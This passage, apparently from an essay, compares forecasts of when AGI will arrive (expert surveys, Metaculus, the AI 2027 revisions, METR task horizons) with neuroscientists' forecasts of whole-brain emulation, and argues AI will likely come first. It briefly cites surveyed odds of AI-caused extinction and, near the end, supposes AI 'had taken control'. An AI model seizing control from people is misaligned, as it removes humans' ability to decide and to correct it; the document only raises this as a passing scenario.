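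The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer survey, gives a later date. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. For the survey, held in April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nine-tenths of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, an even chance by 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with an even chance by 2047.

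The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it, the probability of AGI is roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

The panel's questions were also odd in that the experts had to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. An expert who expected AGI in 2035 but thought colleagues would be slow to admit it should have given a later year. Readers had already complained about this kind of wording in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, and the institute corrected a passage that had presented such an answer as a plain probability.

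AI has already exceeded some of the panel's short-term forecasts. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks lasting 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert did not expect the same success rate on eight-hour tasks until 2030. On the simple curve for time horizons, METR's November result already implies almost seven hours, so AI is likely to reach eight-hour tasks years earlier than the median expert expected.

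In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The survey set a lower bar for AGI, defining it as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 6% thought superintelligence already existed, while 21% expected it in six to ten years and 13% in more than 25. More than half said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with the early dates. The sample is also too small to represent the field.

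Forecasts on prediction platforms have shifted faster than those in surveys. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus, where anyone can make forecasts, went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Estimates from formal models vary much more. The older models that Grace and colleagues list have medians ranging from 2052 to later than 3000, depending on whether the modeller extrapolates computing power or the rate of new insights.

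*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND largely drafted by language models and checked by people, argues that the case for early dates is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved in the same direction. This agreement adds some support, but less than agreement between independent methods would, because the forecasters all watch the same test results and read one another's work.

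The surveys also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median researcher's answer was 10% in 2024, up from 5% the year before. Answers to such questions depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey on human extinction by 2100 from any cause, the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of other events as examples, the median was about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out.

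### "AI 2027" and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known short-timeline forecast and puts superintelligence in 2027. The project has revised its dates several times since. It uses two milestones on the way to superintelligence. An "automated coder" exists when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without any AI.

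| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo's median | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all the authors | 2027 |

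The dates first moved later. According to the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the December model took more account of shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. According to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, he added that the authors' own estimates were already later than 2027 when they published it.

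Then the dates moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited the faster growth of METR's time horizons and the strength of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model. By August, the three forecasters were less satisfied with time horizons as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and these moved the dates slightly earlier.

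The largest change came in November, after METR reported from inside Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by then. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

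They tried several methods, including extending recent trends as straight lines or simple exponentials, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. But most of the methods start from the same few measurements at one company, which are uncertain and hard for outsiders to check. The condition about deliberate slowing also matters, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed some work on their newest models.

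The blogger Zvi was more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and complained that many forecasters were only now accounting for evidence they should have used months earlier. His complaint seems right. Frequent revision is better than stubbornness, but a forecast that moves several years later and then several years earlier within 12 months mostly reflects the latest data. 2027 is a serious possibility, but it is not certain.

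### How past forecasts turned out

AI forecasters have a poor long-term record. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Such forecasts are of very little use for estimating when it will arrive.

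The surveys since 2016 don't follow this pattern, because the predicted time remaining has shrunk much faster than the years have passed. Still, researchers' 2024 estimate of 18 years falls within Armstrong and Sotala's range, so some respondents may simply have chosen a number of years that felt reasonable.

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months usually took six to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but he found that his own forecasts had also been too low. Epoch AI's *How well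 did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast of a different group was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. These forecasters were largely early-career AI professionals who already expected rapid progress.

Mathematics provides the clearest example. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought that only six of 39 tasks would probably take AI more than ten years. One was solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Alpöge proved three years later. But computers can check mathematics unusually easily, so forecasters whose dates were too late for proofs and programs could still be too early for surgery. The date when AI can do every task depends on the last task, not the average one.

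### What neuroscientists expect

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 33 researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 279 people who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The response rates were 12% and 7%, although the organisers offered $75 to the engram researchers and eventually $20 to everyone else.

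Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neurons' connections and synapses' strengths, not of molecular details. That supports the basic idea of copying a brain from its structure. But only 46% agreed that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules, and 32% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, respondents most often chose recordings of the brain's changing activity.

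Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked about an animal's brain preserved perfectly with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory emulate it well enough to reproduce the animal's long-term memories, using activity recordings only from other members of its species. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62%. On the easier question of whether at least some memories could be decoded from a preserved brain, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75% because respondents disagreed about whether structure is enough.

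They also asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that there would be an emulation that behaves indistinguishably from the original brain. This is a much stricter standard than any virtual fly has met.

| Animal | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The 2125 date for human emulation is imprecise because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. Still, the median respondent clearly thought a human emulation was possible this century but unlikely.

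The organisers have an interest in the results. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose in their preprint that CryoDAO, which funds cryopreservation research, paid for the survey. Kendziorra runs Tomorrow Biostasis, which preserves people after death, and McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation. A 40% chance that preservation keeps enough information is good publicity for both organisations, even if revival is a century away. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it is unlikely to have attracted uploading enthusiasts in particular, and the full responses are public.

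People who work on preservation and emulation are often more hopeful. McKenzie's own estimate of the chance that preservation keeps memories is above the survey's median. Eon Systems, which has a product to develop, hopes to emulate a mouse about four decades before the date the neuroscientists forecast. Markram was leading a project to simulate a brain when he made his failed ten-year forecast. One of the older forecasts that Grace and colleagues list, a model based on the progress of brain emulation, has a median of 2064.

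These people know the technology better than most neuroscientists do, but many chose the field because they already believed in it, and some need investors or donors. People interested in uploading aren't always optimistic, though, as Hayworth's criticism of the fly video showed.

### If AI does the neuroscience

The question about emulation dates did not mention AI, so nobody knows how many neuroscientists allowed for its help. A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that AI able to do all intellectual work arrives in year T, and that without it a human emulation would arrive in 2125. Let a be the share of the remaining work that has to happen in a laboratory, and s the factor by which AI speeds up that share. If AI does everything else almost instantly, the emulation arrives in the year

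T + (2125 − T) × a/s

This example assumes that T is 2042, the AI researchers' date, and that half the work needs a laboratory. The emulation then arrives around 2084 if AI doesn't speed up laboratory work, around 2056 if AI makes it three times as fast, and around 2046 if AI makes it ten times as fast. These inputs are guesses, but whatever their values, if people get the emulation early because AI helped them, the AI must have come first.

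There are good reasons to expect a large speed-up. Software is already taking over proofreading, the largest cost in Wellcome's estimate for a mouse brain. AI could also design experiments, infer the properties of neurons from recordings, and write better models. Money might matter as much as intelligence, since a small part of what the largest technology companies spend on data centres would transform such a small field.

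One argument against a very fast speed-up is that some biological steps are slow. Fixing, staining and expanding a brain takes weeks, no matter how intelligent the person or machine in charge is, and neurons grown in a dish need months to mature. More microscopes would speed up the scanning, but some steps can't start until others finish. A detailed scan destroys the brain, so researchers would want to emulate at least one mouse, and probably several, before trying it on a person. They would also need to know how synapses change over hours and days, and they can't yet follow individual synapses throughout a living brain for that long. If the sceptical neuroscientists are right that structure alone is not enough, even a superintelligence couldn't recover memories that the tissue doesn't contain.

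People might also lose interest in brain emulation, since companies with superhuman AI would not need the emulated workers that Hanson imagined. The remaining demand would come from people who wanted to survive as software and researchers who wanted to understand the brain. If AI had taken control by then, they might not get to decide whether to develop emulation.

Even superhuman AI would probably need more than a year to emulate a person, and could need decades if the rules of learning turn out to be complicated. If the AI researchers' date is roughly right, the neuroscientists' date of 2125 is probably too late, because even decades of work would end much sooner. If AI stalls, 2125 remains a reasonable guess, though perhaps an optimistic one given forty years of work on the worm.

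Emulation could come first only if it arrived unusually early and AI arrived unusually late. The neuroscientists' median estimate is about a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, and the 2026 panel's answers imply at most a 40% chance that AGI will not exist by then. If the two were independent, the chance of a human emulation but no AGI in 2075 would be at most 4%. The true chance is probably lower, because neuroscientists would lack their best new tool if AI progressed slowly. Moravec recommended uploading so that people could keep up with their machines, but on these forecasts the machines would already be ahead when the first person was uploaded.
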